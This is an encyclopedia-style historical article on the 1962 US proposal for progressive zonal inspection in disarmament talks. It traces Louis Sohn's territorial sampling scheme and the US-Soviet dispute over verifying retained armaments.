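# Progressive zonal inspection: the 1962 plan to verify disarmament by sampling territory

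## The dispute over arms inspection before 1962

Progressive zonal inspection was a proposed method of checking that states were disarming as they had agreed. Each state would divide its territory into zones, and international inspectors would inspect more of them as the state gave up more of its weapons. The United States put the method forward at Geneva in April 1962, adapting an idea of Louis Sohn, a Harvard law professor. The plan responded to a dispute with the Soviet Union over arms inspection that dated back to 1946.

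Lawrence Finkelstein's *Arms inspection* (1962), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, summarized each side's position in a slogan. The Soviet slogan was "no more control than there is disarmament", and the Western one was "no more disarmament than there is control". At the time, "control" meant inspection and verification. The two slogans are compatible on paper, since a treaty under which inspection and disarmament grow at the same pace satisfies both. The governments disagreed about what the inspectors would inspect.

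### General and complete disarmament

In 1962 the Soviet and American governments were both offering, at least formally, to abolish their armed forces under what was called general and complete disarmament. Valerian Zorin and Adlai Stevenson, the Soviet and American ambassadors to the United Nations, set out what this covered in the *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* (1961). Each state would keep only the non-nuclear arms and forces it needed to maintain order at home and protect its citizens, and would supply men to a United Nations peace force. States would disband their armies, close their bases, eliminate nuclear, chemical and bacteriological stockpiles and every means of delivering them, and end arms production, military training and military budgets. They would do this in stages, with a time limit for each.

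General and complete disarmament was an old goal of Soviet diplomacy. Potyarkin and Kortunov (1986), in *The USSR Proposes Disarmament*, an official Soviet collection, trace it to a draft convention that Moscow sent to a League of Nations commission in February 1928 and that the British, French, Japanese and American delegations rejected as too simple. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, revived the goal before the UN General Assembly in September 1959 with a plan to achieve it in four years. Two months later the Assembly called on all governments to work towards it. After that, both sides needed a complete plan, whatever they thought of the prospects.

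The Soviet Union and the United States each had reasons to support general and complete disarmament. The United Nations' *First Committee, 1195th Meeting* (1961), the summary record of a debate that November, reports Zorin's argument that science had made partial programmes useless, since states could cut their forces considerably and still be able to kill hundreds of millions of people. Stevenson said in the same debate that thermonuclear war could no longer serve any national interest. McCloy and Dean's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, a secret cable the American negotiators sent from New York in September 1961, recommended a joint statement with Moscow partly because it would "break Soviet monopoly on general and complete disarmament".

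The forum for negotiations changed several times. A committee of ten nations, five from each bloc, began work in March 1960 and collapsed that June when the communist delegations walked out. In December 1961 the General Assembly endorsed a larger body, the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, which added eight neutral states: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic. This Geneva committee first met on 14 March 1962, without France, which refused to take part. The Soviet delegation submitted a full draft treaty on the second day, and the American outline followed on 18 April. *Communication dated 31 May 1962 from the Co-Chairmen of the Conference* (Zorin and Dean, 1962) contains the committee's first progress report, which the two men signed for the Soviet Union and the United States.

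### Burning weapons and counting what is left

Suppose a state declares 1,000 missiles and agrees to burn 100 of them. Inspectors need access to only one site, the place of destruction, where they count 100 burnt missiles and report that the state has kept its promise.

Suppose a state declares 1,000 missiles and inspectors watch it burn 100. Only the state knows whether 900 remain, because everyone else is subtracting the number the inspectors saw burned from a number the state supplied. The inspectors would see the same fire if the state had started with 1,300 missiles and still had 1,200, or if its factories had built another 100 during the year and replaced the ones it burned.

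Verifying the 900 is a much larger job. Inspectors can count the missiles at declared bases, but a cheating state will keep the extra ones at undeclared sites. To rule that out, inspectors need some kind of access to the rest of the country, including its factories.

Arthur Dean, the American delegate at Geneva, held that the nature of an obligation determines the control it needs, and Finkelstein worked out the implications. If a state promises to destroy a fixed number of tanks or warships, watching the destruction is enough, because the weapons are gone for good. A percentage cut is harder to verify, because someone must also confirm the original total. For example, a state with 1,300 missiles must destroy 130 to make a 10 per cent cut, so if it destroys only 100, it has cheated by 30. A ceiling on forces requires a count of the forces that remain. A ban on production requires continuing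 inspection, since a state may close one factory and secretly open another.

Finkelstein found it hard to see how anyone could reasonably dispute this, and the logic seems sound. It also applies to the Soviet Union's own proposals. The Soviet draft treaty set a ceiling of 1.7 million men for each of the two powers at the end of its first stage, and inspectors could not verify that ceiling by watching demobilised soldiers go home. Abolishing a whole category of weapon leaves the same difficulty, because zero is also a level that has to be verified. A state that declares 1,000 missiles and burns them all may still have 300 hidden in a forest, and those 300 matter far more once its rival has none.

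Retained armaments posed a different problem from nuclear tests, which the same governments were negotiating to ban at the time, because a missile in a shed produces no signal to guide inspectors. Under the Western test-ban proposals of 1961, inspectors would have used seismograph readings to decide where to go. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, could therefore assure the Geneva committee in March 1962 that the inspected areas would come to at most one part in 2,000 of Soviet territory in a year.

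### From the Baruch Plan to the joint statement

From the start, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether controls or disarmament should come first. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to put dangerous atomic activities under international ownership or management. The United States would give up its bombs once an adequate control system was working. The Soviet counter-proposal of the same month called for a ban on atomic weapons and the destruction of all stocks within three months of a treaty's entry into force. States would then have another six months to pass laws punishing violations. The Soviet Union later made clear that controls would begin only when the prohibitions were in effect.

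Positions then shifted, the Soviet one more than the slogans suggest. In May 1955 the Soviet Union conceded that a state could secretly make nuclear weapons despite any international control. In March 1956 it proposed cuts in conventional forces under a control body with unlimited access to military units, depots, bases and arms factories. This would have opened conventional armaments in general to inspection, including those that states were keeping. By 1960 the Soviet position had narrowed again, and inspectors would count only the forces and installations that a government said it was eliminating.

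Between June and September 1961, John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, negotiated with Zorin in Washington, Moscow and New York, trying to agree on principles before the two powers returned to a conference. An early difficulty was whether first measures could take effect while work on the full treaty continued. When McCloy asked about this, Zorin answered that the Soviet government did not rule out some separate measures, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 5878 to Certain Diplomatic Missions, June 30*.

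By 18 September the Soviet side had accepted the American draft except for one passage at the end of the sixth paragraph. The passage would have required verification of the forces and weapons that states kept, as well as of the reductions, to ensure that what remained did not "exceed agreed levels at any stage". McCloy and Dean advised Washington to drop it. They argued that refusing a text Moscow had otherwise accepted would look like a pretext, and that the United States could instead protect its position by filing a memorandum with the UN, writing the point into its own disarmament plan, repeating it in debate, and sending Zorin a formal letter. Rusk agreed on 19 September that this was acceptable, though he wanted the press to understand that the statement was not a disarmament agreement.

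The two governments issued the joint statement the next day. The remaining text of its sixth paragraph was strong but did not settle the central question of what inspectors had to verify. Zorin and Stevenson committed their governments to control strict enough to give "firm assurance that all parties are honouring their obligations", and to an International Disarmament Organization, within the framework of the United Nations, whose inspectors would have "unrestricted access without veto to all places" as necessary for effective verification. An American could read the first phrase as covering retained armaments, since keeping below a ceiling is an obligation. But the same paragraph describes the organisation's task as control over and inspection of disarmament, which is the Soviet formula.

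In a letter to Zorin also dated 20 September, McCloy restated the missing passage as American policy and called it "a key element in the United States position". Zorin replied the same day, and the Soviet Union continued to refuse what it called control over armaments. The negotiators had agreed on eight principles but recorded their main disagreement in the covering letters.

Eight weeks later both sides explained their positions in the General Assembly's First Committee. Zorin said that the Soviet Union wanted strict control over every disarmament measure from the beginning, without a veto, and with inspectors free to go wherever their duties required. He opposed control over the weapons that states retained, saying that it would do nothing to enforce disarmament, would give an advantage to any state with aggressive intentions, and was in practice legalised espionage. He also thought the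 inspection in the American plan of September 1961 was badly out of proportion to the disarmament. As he read the plan, the only practical disarmament in its first stage was a cut to 2.1 million men on each side, yet inspectors would cover all remaining forces and weapons as well as the atomic industry.

Stevenson answered that there was no point in watching a state destroy one weapon if it might be building two others, and that the exercise could become a public scrapping of obsolete equipment. States would "disarm in public while remaining perfectly free to rearm in private", in the words of the United Nations record. He argued that the danger came from the weapons that remained, however many had been destroyed. He also cited Soviet breaches of earlier agreements, including the moratorium on nuclear tests that Moscow had broken that August.

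### Control in the Soviet draft treaty

The Soviet Union formalized its position in the draft treaty of 15 March 1962, which proposed disarmament in three stages over four years. In the first stage, states would eliminate all means of delivering nuclear weapons, including missiles, aircraft, warships and nuclear-capable artillery, and close all foreign bases. In the second, they would destroy their nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons.

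Inspectors from the International Disarmament Organization would verify that states had carried out each of these measures, but would have no authority over armaments not yet due for reduction. The next stage could begin only after the organisation had confirmed that states had completed all the measures in the current one and that any extra verification for the next stage was ready. This was a real concession to the West, because earlier Soviet plans had moved from stage to stage automatically, but it was hard to reconcile with the fixed timetable. Communist, Western and neutral states would share control of the organisation, an arrangement known as the troika, and decisions would require a two-thirds vote.

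Inspectors would gain "the right of access at any time to any point" in every country only after disarmament was complete. Aerial photography could not start until then either. The Soviets reasoned that states would by that point have nothing to hide.

The sequence makes some sense. A state may lose a good deal by opening its bases to inspectors while it is still armed, but little after it has given up its weapons. Moscow could also say that its plan left much less to inspect, because it would scrap all delivery vehicles at the outset. The weakness, as in the missile example, is that nobody would have the right to search for a hidden reserve during the years when it would do most damage. The United States and Britain would also have lost their main means of deterrence, including bombers and overseas bases, in the first stage, before that right existed.

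Khrushchev regularly replied that the West could write whatever control provisions it liked if it accepted the Soviet disarmament programme. Finkelstein gave this little credit because such general assertions had not led to agreement on details. But he also doubted that inspection was always the true obstacle. He suspected that both powers had at times argued about inspection to avoid bargaining over particular weapons, which could reveal their strategic worries. The British disarmament campaigner Philip Noel-Baker held that the disputes of 1952 and of 1954 to 1957 had really been about the size of the cuts. If so, a better inspection scheme could remove one obstacle to a treaty and still not lead to one.

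### What secrecy was worth

Even fully reciprocal inspection would have disadvantaged the Soviet Union more than the United States. In Finkelstein's judgement, Soviet military strength depended far more on secrecy than Western strength did, and Moscow probably already knew a good deal about where American forces were. The West would therefore have learned more from equal access than the Soviet Union would.

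Some of the information inspectors needed was dangerous to give away. To check a limit on missiles, they would have to visit launching sites, and a list of launching sites is also a list of targets. Western delegates tended to treat the charge of espionage as propaganda, which it was, but it also had a basis, because an honest inspector checking the missiles a country retained would have collected the same facts as a spy.

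Secrecy may also have hidden the size of the Soviet force. Zorin told the First Committee that everyone knew the Soviet Union was ahead in the means of delivering nuclear weapons. According to Finkelstein, the American plan of 1962 assumed that the United States was ahead. The two claims could not both be right, and a verified count of retained armaments would have shown which was wrong.

Inspection also raised a political problem. Finkelstein thought secrecy was essential to governing communist states, and cited the British scholar Hedley Bull, who believed inspectors could hardly do their work without undermining the whole character of Soviet society. Rusk told the Geneva committee that "secrecy and disarmament are fundamentally incompatible". To Moscow, that must have sounded like a demand to change its system of government in return for a treaty. Finkelstein thought Americans might not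 welcome inspectors either, since visits might expose industrial and commercial secrets, but the United States would have had to change less to accommodate them.

The Soviet advantage was shrinking. American U-2 aircraft had already photographed a great deal, and Finkelstein thought some of the unidentified satellites then in orbit were probably doing the same. He expected satellites to be good at detecting fixed installations and slow changes, but much less useful against missile submarines, which hide by moving. He did not believe that governments could yet negotiate inspection thorough enough to give full confidence. Progress would depend on whether they could accept arrangements with "a high tolerance of error", which would let small violations through but catch any that could upset the military balance.

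## Louis Sohn's plan to disarm one territory at a time, 1961

Louis Sohn believed that the United States and the Soviet Union could both have what they were asking for. In a March 1961 talk, reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Sohn Discusses Arms Control*, he said that both countries wanted disarmament and disagreed only about how to achieve it. That was charitable, given Finkelstein's suspicion that both had at times argued about inspection to avoid bargaining over weapons. But if Sohn was right, a better-designed inspection system could end the dispute.

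Sohn was a lawyer interested in how a disarmament agreement would work once governments had signed it. He contributed an article on adjudication and enforcement to *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the journal *Daedalus*. His inspection plan started from the Soviet principle that control should be proportional to disarmament, so that a 10 per cent cut in arms would bring a 10 per cent increase in inspection. Sohn measured inspection by territory. After the first 10 per cent cut, inspectors would have full access to a tenth of the country and, in the simplest version of the plan, none to the rest.

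### The inspection zones of 1957 and 1958

Governments had already discussed opening parts of their countries to inspection, but diplomats would have fixed those areas in advance. In June 1957 the Eisenhower administration was prepared to let aircraft and ground teams watch for signs of a surprise attack inside zones named in a treaty. Its opening offer, in the State Department's *US Position on First Phase of Disarmament*, was a zone covering all of the United States and the Soviet Union, and Canada if the Canadians agreed. If the Soviets refused, the United States would accept a much smaller zone: nearly everything north of the Arctic Circle, Alaska and the Aleutian Islands, the Kamchatka Peninsula, the Kurile Islands, and Soviet territory east of 160 degrees longitude. American negotiators needed a new decision from their government before they could offer more American territory in exchange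 for more Soviet territory.

Secretary of State John Foster Dulles proposed the Arctic zone to the Soviet Union that summer, along with possible zones in Europe. Zorin asked why the West had included the Arctic, where nobody lived, but left out its own bases in Africa, Japan and Pakistan, as the New Zealand newspaper Press reported in *West's Plan on Arms* (1957).

Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, tried again in January 1958. He proposed one zone in central Europe and the western Soviet Union, running from 3 to 28 degrees east and from the 45th parallel to the Arctic Circle. A second would cover eastern Siberia, the Arctic, western Canada and the north-western United States. According to the National Security Council (1958) record, Dulles objected that Americans disliked gerrymandering. He expected members of Congress from the West Coast to resist opening their region to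 Soviet inspectors while the rest of the country stayed closed. He also agreed with the Joint Chiefs of Staff that Stassen's zones heavily favoured the Soviet Union in military and industrial terms.

Dulles still found a use for the Arctic zone in April 1958, when he planned to propose it in the UN Security Council in reply to a Soviet complaint. He was sure that Moscow would veto it, which would "put us in the position we want to be in", according to the State Department's *Record of Telephone Conversation Between Quarles and John Foster Dulles*.

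Inspectors in these zones could have warned of an attack from the areas they watched, but they could not have verified disarmament elsewhere. A government that knows years ahead that inspectors will be in Kamchatka can keep its undeclared missiles in the Urals. Finding no missiles in Kamchatka is then no evidence about the rest of the country, because Kamchatka was not chosen as a sample of it. Every boundary also favoured one side or the other, so the two sides had to bargain over each one.

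Henry Kissinger, then also at Harvard, published a plan in July 1960 that had part of the same weakness. *Compendium of Arms Control Verification Proposals* (Crawford, Cleminson and colleagues, 1982), a catalogue compiled at Canada's defence department, summarizes it. Each nuclear power would designate some regions as free of retaliatory weapons and open them to unlimited inspection. Other regions could hold a fixed number of weapons, which inspectors would count perhaps twice a year. The plan would have covered much more ground than the Arctic zone, but the state under inspection would still have decided which regions were always open.

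### One side divides, the other chooses

Sohn's main innovation was to let a country's rival choose which territory it would disarm. Each country would distribute its arms among ten territories, then completely disarm the one its rival chose, under full control. Sohn set out the idea in "Phasing of Arms Reduction: The Territorial Method", a chapter in *Arms reduction*, edited by Frisch (1961). The collection came out of a summer study that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences held in 1960.

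In Sohn's plan, a state divides its territory into ten zones and its rival chooses one. The state loses the weapons in that zone and keeps those in the other nine. Because the rival chooses, the state has a reason to make all ten zones equally valuable, just as a child cutting a cake has a reason to cut evenly when another child gets first pick.

Suppose a state has 1,000 missiles and puts 100 in each of ten zones. It loses 100 whichever zone its rival chooses. If it instead puts 400 in one zone and about 67 in each of the other nine, a rival that knows these totals will choose the zone with 400. If the rival also began with 1,000 missiles but spread them evenly, it will have 900 left and the first state will have 600. The first state will then have two-thirds as many missiles as its rival after every later round, until both reach zero. No arrangement is better than the even one, because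 if any zone holds fewer than 100 missiles, another must hold more.

The argument is weaker if the rival does not know where the missiles are. Its choice is then effectively random and removes 100 missiles on average, however the state distributes them. In the uneven case, the state has one chance in ten of losing 400 and nine chances in ten of losing about 67. A cautious government would still spread its missiles evenly to avoid the risk of losing 400, but a government willing to gamble might not. This would have mattered in 1961. Moscow probably knew more about where American forces were than Washington knew about Soviet ones, so the United States would have had the stronger reason to divide its forces evenly.

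Sohn described the steps in more detail in a September 1962 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Crawford and colleagues also summarize. An international inspectorate, rather than the rival, would choose the zone. Inspectors would seal its borders so that no weapons could leave, and the state would demilitarize it. Inspectors would enter only after that, to check that the state had destroyed all the weapons and that no factory there was still making them. They would then go on to the next zone.

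This procedure requires no inventory, which removes one of the worst problems in verifying a percentage cut. If a state that admits to 1,000 missiles really has 1,300 and has spread them evenly, the chosen zone contains 130, and the state must destroy all of them. The inspectors do not need to know whether the right number was 100 or 130, because any missile left in the zone is a violation. The state could put its 300 extra missiles in one zone and hope that the inspectorate chose another, but it would run the same risk again in every round.

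### What each side would get

The plan's attraction for the Soviet Union was that nine-tenths of the country would stay closed while it still held nine-tenths of its weapons. Inspectors would also enter the open zone after the weapons had gone. This answered the Soviet complaint about targets fairly directly, because any launching sites the inspectors listed there would no longer be worth bombing.

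Sohn's plan would have given the West the right to search for hidden weapons from the first step, whereas the Soviet draft treaty of 1962 would have withheld that right until disarmament was complete. Inspectors would at first have searched only a tenth of the country, but they would have covered everything there, including places the government had not declared. They would not have verified the weapons a state kept in the other nine zones until each zone's turn came, so the United States would not have had the immediate check on retained armaments that it had sought from Zorin in 1961.

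Sohn's plan did less to address the political side of Soviet secrecy. The inspectors would still be foreigners with full access to a tenth of the Soviet Union, and after five rounds to half of it. Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist, considered this problem in *The Hard Way to Peace* (1962). He too wanted to divide a country into ten zones and disarm one a year, though he left the areas containing nuclear weapons for later. According to Crawford and colleagues, his inspectors would live in isolated quarters or in large cities accustomed to foreigners, be ordered not to fraternize with the population, and take their holidays abroad. These precautions seem unlikely to have reassured a government worried that inspectors might weaken its authority.

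### Movable weapons

The plan depends on keeping weapons in place once everyone knows which zone will be disarmed. Aircraft could leave within minutes. If a state has 100 of its 1,000 missiles in the chosen zone and can drive 60 of them across the boundary overnight, it loses only 40 and keeps 960 in the other nine zones.

In "Territorial Arms Control", a chapter published in 1962, Sohn proposed stationing inspectors before a region was chosen. As Crawford and colleagues describe it, teams would take up posts on the borders between all the regions and at the main road, rail and air centres. The international organization or the other parties would then choose a region at random, without warning the state. The teams around that region would stay in place, and the rest would leave their posts to help search it.

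This would probably work against trucks and trains. But the Inspection Study Group, a U.S. government interagency panel that examined the subject in 1962, found that guarding every zonal boundary in a country would take too many inspectors to be practical. It recommended guarding only the chosen zone. Until inspectors arrived after the zone was announced, the group hoped to halt traffic out of it for a few hours while aircraft watched for violations. Even then, watching transport would take more inspectors than any other part of the system.

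### Factories and geography

A government can move missiles from one zone to another before the process starts, but it cannot divide a shipyard among ten zones. If a country builds all its submarines in one place and the rival chooses that zone first, the country loses its entire submarine industry in a nominal 10 per cent cut. If the rival leaves that zone until last, the yard can keep building submarines for most of the disarmament process. A state can also replace the weapons it gives up in one zone with new ones from factories in the other nine.

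Sohn dealt with production separately. In "Territorial Arms Control", each state would give the international organization a list of facilities, and fixed teams would watch those facilities continuously from the start, wherever in the country they were. The *Bulletin* article describes a second version of the plan, in which each state would disclose the locations of all its arms factories and inspectors would verify that production had stopped, visiting if necessary. The locations of forces and weapons would stay secret until the inspectorate chose a zone.

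This closed the gap but made the plan less attractive to Moscow than the original. Inspectors would now work throughout the Soviet Union during the first step, when only a tenth of the weapons were gone. Sohn could correctly reply that a list of factories is less useful for a surprise attack than a list of missile sites, but a government planning for a long war would want both.

Geography causes a similar problem. Naval bases have to be on a coast, and ten areas of equal size will not contain equal forces in a country as unevenly settled as the Soviet Union. A state can partly solve this by moving the boundaries instead of the weapons. Under a draft treaty by Sohn and Grenville Clark, published in 1964, each country would draw its zones so that each zone contained about a tenth of its military resources. But it may be impossible for one set of boundaries to divide tanks, bombers, missiles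 and ships equally. A state might then lose a tenth of its tanks and a third of its submarines in one round.

The second version in the *Bulletin* avoided that result by separating the cuts from the zones. Every state would reduce all its major armaments by, say, 10 per cent and declare the total level of armaments in each zone. When the inspectorate chose a zone, the state would hand over a detailed inventory with locations, which inspectors would check on the ground and from the air. An uneven division would no longer upset the military balance, because both sides would lose the same share of each kind of weapon wherever the inspectors went.

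The drawback of this version was that it relied on inventories again. Under zonal disarmament, inspectors only had to establish that a zone was empty, but now they had to compare what they found with a number supplied by the government. "Territorial Arms Control" has the same two-step check. The state declares national and regional totals before the choice of region and a detailed list for the chosen region immediately afterwards, and the two should agree. A state that lies about its total then has to make the lie consistent in all ten regions without knowing which one inspectors will search.

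### Keeping a deterrent in every zone

Zonal disarmament also left parts of a country without any weapons while its rival was still heavily armed. In November 1962, in a paper for a summer study at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, Sohn distinguished "zonal disarmament" from "zonal inspection". He also proposed a third approach that would let states keep a minimum deterrent until the end.

Crawford and colleagues report that each state would again divide itself into a number of zones, such as ten, and agree how many strategic weapons it could keep in each. Once a zone was chosen, the state would have a fixed period, perhaps a month, to destroy the surplus there, while inspectors only watched traffic leaving the zone. Inspectors would then enter, confirm that only the permitted number remained, and mark each weapon with a permanent number to check on later visits, possibly in a radioactive paint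 that nobody could duplicate. The zone would stay open to random inspection, but limits on the number of visits each year and on the share of weapons inspectors could examine would keep them from learning too much about where the weapons were.

Sohn thought this would let a state conceal that it was behind. Suppose each side may keep 20 missiles in a zone. One side has 100 in the chosen zone and destroys 80, while the other has 60 and destroys 40. Inspectors who enter a month later find 20 in each case and never learn which side had more. This would have helped the Soviet Union, which was far behind the United States in strategic delivery vehicles in 1961 and 1962, regardless of what Zorin said in public. Inspectors would also have verified the final level rather than the size of the cut. In the terms of the earlier dispute, they would have been inspecting retained armaments, but only after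 those had fallen to a level both sides had agreed to reveal.

The 1964 draft treaty returned to a simpler timetable. States would cut their total forces by 10 per cent every six months for five years, and in each period inspectors would search one of the ten zones completely. Each zone would remain open after its inspection. Until disarmament was complete, aircraft could fly only over zones under inspection or already inspected, so the area exposed to aerial photography would grow at the same rate as the cuts.

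### From Sohn to the American plan

The best evidence that Sohn influenced the Geneva talks comes from the House of Commons. On 11 April 1962 the Labour member Tom Driberg asked whether the conference had thoroughly examined "the Sohn sampling scheme". Edward Heath, answering for the government, said that Lord Home, the British foreign secretary, had told the conference on 20 March that inspection by sampling held considerable promise. Heath called sampling "the essence of Dr. Sohn's proposals", according to Hansard (1962). He added that Rusk had said on 27 March that the United States was ready to present detailed plans and had proposed a special sub-committee to study the subject. The Soviet delegation had shown no interest in the sub-committee and had not replied when Home asked for its views.

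A week later Dean presented the American plan. *New Arms Plan* (1962), a Reuters dispatch in Press, reported that it contained suggestions for "progressive zonal inspection of selected areas". That November, Finkelstein called the plan's zonal scheme ingenious, associated it with Sohn by name, and referred readers to the 1961 chapter.

Together these are strong evidence that the idea came from Sohn, though they do not show who brought it into the American government. Others were also thinking about inspection by area. Crawford and colleagues note that Jerome Wiesner, who became President Kennedy's science adviser in 1961, published a proposal that year to verify missile cuts partly through random ground inspections, extended area by area. He may have made officials more receptive to Sohn's scheme or contributed ideas of his own.

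The Americans kept Sohn's idea of dividing a country into zones and letting others choose among them, but they did not adopt zonal disarmament. States would reduce their weapons nationwide, and the choice of zones would determine only where inspectors could go.

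## The zonal inspection clause in the United States outline of April 1962

The zonal scheme takes up about a page of the outline that Arthur Dean presented at Geneva on 18 April 1962. It appears under Stage I, in the third paragraph of part G, which describes the work of the International Disarmament Organization. In the statement that opens *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (1962), a pamphlet from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, President Kennedy called the outline the most comprehensive and specific set of disarmament proposals that any country had ever made. That description was fair for the schedule of cuts but less so for the zones, which the Americans offered only as an example of how inspection might work.

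### The cuts in arms

The outline had three stages. In Stage I, states would cut their major weapons by 30 per cent over three years, removing 10 per cent of the original number each year. In Stage II, they would halve what remained over another three years, bringing the total cut to 65 per cent. In Stage III, they would give up the rest, apart from the non-nuclear arms they needed to keep order at home. The Americans set no length for Stage III but wanted states to finish it as promptly as possible.

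The Stage I cuts applied to ten categories of weapon, from intercontinental bombers and missiles to tanks, artillery and warships of 400 tons or more. States would declare each type within a category separately and, apart from some adjustments for new production, cut each type by 30 per cent. The United States would list its B-52 bombers and its Atlas, Titan and Polaris missiles, among others. The United States and the Soviet Union would also reduce their forces to 2.1 million men each in Stage I and to half that in Stage II, when the weapons cuts would extend to small arms and other light equipment.

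In Stage I, states would stop making fissile material for weapons, and the two powers would transfer some of their existing stock to other uses, but nobody would have to reduce a stockpile of nuclear warheads until Stage II. Warheads were left out of the 30 per cent cut because stockpiles were so difficult to inspect, according to Foster (1962), *Memorandum for the File, March 9*, in which William Foster, the agency's director, recorded decisions Kennedy made that day.

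### Three kinds of verification

Inspectors would verify the arms cuts at agreed depots. In the first part of each year, a state would bring a tenth of its original weapons to these depots under the organisation's supervision. In the second part, it would destroy them or convert them to peaceful uses. The Soviet Union already accepted this kind of inspection.

Limits on production and testing called for visits to factories and test sites. Each state would declare the nature and location of all such facilities, and inspectors would have access to them anywhere in the country, regardless of zone. Inspectors would therefore have worked across the Soviet Union from the first year, even if few zones were open.

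The zones were only for the remaining task, which was to make sure that states kept no more weapons than the agreed levels and did nothing forbidden in secret. Elsewhere in the outline, most limits on production require inspectors to verify the limit at declared locations and to provide assurance that nothing is going on at undeclared ones. A list of factories is enough for the first duty, but the second requires some right to search unlisted places, and zones were a way of limiting that right.

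As a general rule, the extent of inspection would depend on the amount of disarmament under way and on the risk that violations would pose to the other parties. Linking inspection to the amount of disarmament partly met the Soviet demand that control should not outpace disarmament.

### The zonal procedure

Each state would first divide its territory into an agreed number of zones, and other states could select any of them for inspection from the start of Stage I. Unlike the Arctic plan of 1957, this left no part of the country safe for hiding weapons, even if only a few zones were inspected. But each state would draw its own zone boundaries, and the outline required only that the zones be "appropriate". Finkelstein expected governments to draw them in whatever way best served their security.

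At the start of each yearly step, the state would declare the total weapons, forces and other restricted activities in each zone, but not where in the zone they were. A state with 1,000 missiles in 20 zones might declare 50 in each. As in Sohn's two-step check, these numbers would have to agree with the national inventory that the state also declared, which would make it harder to lie about the total. An enemy planning an attack would learn very little from them, because even a twentieth of the Soviet Union was about twice the size of France. States would make a new declaration each year because the totals would change as weapons went to the depots.

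Other states would then choose the zones for inspection. The outline barred the state under inspection and "any Party associated with it" from choosing, which presumably meant that Poland could not choose a Soviet zone or Britain an American one. Otherwise a state could have asked an ally to choose zones where inspectors would find no violations.

Once the state knew which zone had been chosen, it would disclose the exact location of everything it had declared there. This would make the search much simpler. If the state listed 50 missiles at five bases, inspectors could count those and spend the rest of their time searching elsewhere in the zone. A missile found in a barn 100 kilometres away would clearly be a violation, because the state had just had the chance to list it. The state would reveal the positions of its missiles in that zone but keep the others secret.

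The inspection would include a watch for undeclared movements into or out of the zone. A state might move hidden missiles out, or move missiles in if it had declared more than the zone actually held. Declared movements could continue, since weapons in the zone could not otherwise reach the depots.

The outline did not explain how anyone would keep this watch, but in a separate part on reducing the risk of war, the Americans proposed observation posts at major ports, railway centres, highways, river crossings and air bases. These posts might have eased the task that the Inspection Study Group considered most labour-intensive.

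Inspectors would search the zone from the air and with mobile teams on the ground. They would have "free and unimpeded" access, but only to what was relevant to the measures they were verifying. That would plainly include a shed large enough to hold a missile, but it is less clear whether it would include a ministry's files. The outline left the specific arrangements to an annex that the parties had yet to negotiate.

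A zone would stay open to further inspection while inspectors moved on to others. If zones closed again, a state could move its hidden missiles into each one as soon as the inspectors left. Because zones would stay open, coverage could only grow. It would extend to the whole country by the end of Stage III, when a secret stock would be most dangerous, and verification would continue after that.

### What the Americans left open

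The outline firmly proposed only the general rule relating inspection to disarmament and risk. Under the outline, this "might be accomplished, for example," by a zonal arrangement with these features. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency used the same "might, for example" in its summary of the outline. A government could therefore have accepted the rule and asked for something other than zones.

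The Americans did not specify how many zones there would be. If there were five, opening the first would expose about a fifth of the country to inspection for a one-tenth cut in its weapons. Inspectors could match their access to the cuts almost exactly with 100 zones, but they would have much more border to watch for every square kilometre they searched.

The outline also left to negotiation how many zones would open in Stage I, and when. Timing matters even within a year, because a state would not destroy weapons until the second part of each step. If two of 20 zones opened in January, inspectors would have access to a tenth of the country for months before the state destroyed its first missile, whereas if they opened in December, the state would go most of the year without any check on what it was keeping.

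Finkelstein pointed out that the outline also did not require zones to be chosen at random. Its wording allowed other states to draw lots or pick zones deliberately. He thought governments with good intelligence services would try to steer the choice in their own interests. This could help catch violations. If American satellites photographed suspicious building work in one Soviet zone, the United States would want inspectors to go there, and a lottery would probably send them somewhere else. But Moscow could reasonably fear that the Americans would use the same freedom to open the zones with the most valuable targets.

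### A schedule with 20 zones

The simplest assumption for filling in the missing numbers is that the share of zones open to inspection always equals the share of weapons a state has given up. The table applies this to a state with 20 zones and 1,000 missiles spread evenly among them.

| End of | Total cut | Zones open | Missiles left | In open zones | In closed zones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage I, first year | 10% | 2 | 900 | 90 | 810 |
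| Stage I, second year | 20% | 4 | 800 | 160 | 640 |
| Stage I, third year | 30% | 6 | 700 | 210 | 490 |
| Stage II | 65% | 13 | 350 | about 228 | about 122 |
| Stage III | 100% | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns can be calculated from x, the fraction of its missiles that a state has given up and also the fraction of its zones that it has opened. The open zones hold x(1 − x) of the original force, and the closed zones hold (1 − x)². The share in open zones is largest when x is one half, where it equals one quarter, so on this schedule inspectors would never know the positions of more than 250 of the original 1,000 missiles at once.

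The number of missiles in closed zones, however, would fall much faster than the total. By the end of Stage II, the state would have only about 122 missiles in places its rivals did not know. A government that relied on secrecy to protect its missiles might have found the later steps much harder to tolerate than the early ones.

The outline did not fix the ratio between the percentage of zones opened and the percentage of weapons cut. Its introduction provided for disarmament and verification to advance "progressively and proportionately", which suggests equal percentages, and in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament the British delegate, Godber, matched 10 per cent of the zones to a 10 per cent cut in weapons. But the American rule also took account of risk. A hundred secret missiles would matter much more when each side had 350 than when each had 1,000, so a government could have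 cited risk as a reason to open zones faster than weapons were cut.

The cuts also convert less neatly into whole zones after Stage I. If Stage II had three equal yearly steps, the first two would bring the total cut to about 42 and then 53 per cent, or 8.3 and 10.7 zones, so the parties would have had to agree on how to round.

### Weapons in an open zone

The American clause, unlike Sohn's original plan, would have let an open zone keep its permitted share of weapons. In the example above, after a 10 per cent cut, inspectors would have found 45 missiles in each of the two open zones under the American clause and none under Sohn's plan.

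This change kept some weapons in every region and stopped the military balance from depending on which zone a rival chose. The United States would also be able to check retained armaments in the first year, which it had failed to get Zorin to accept in 1961.

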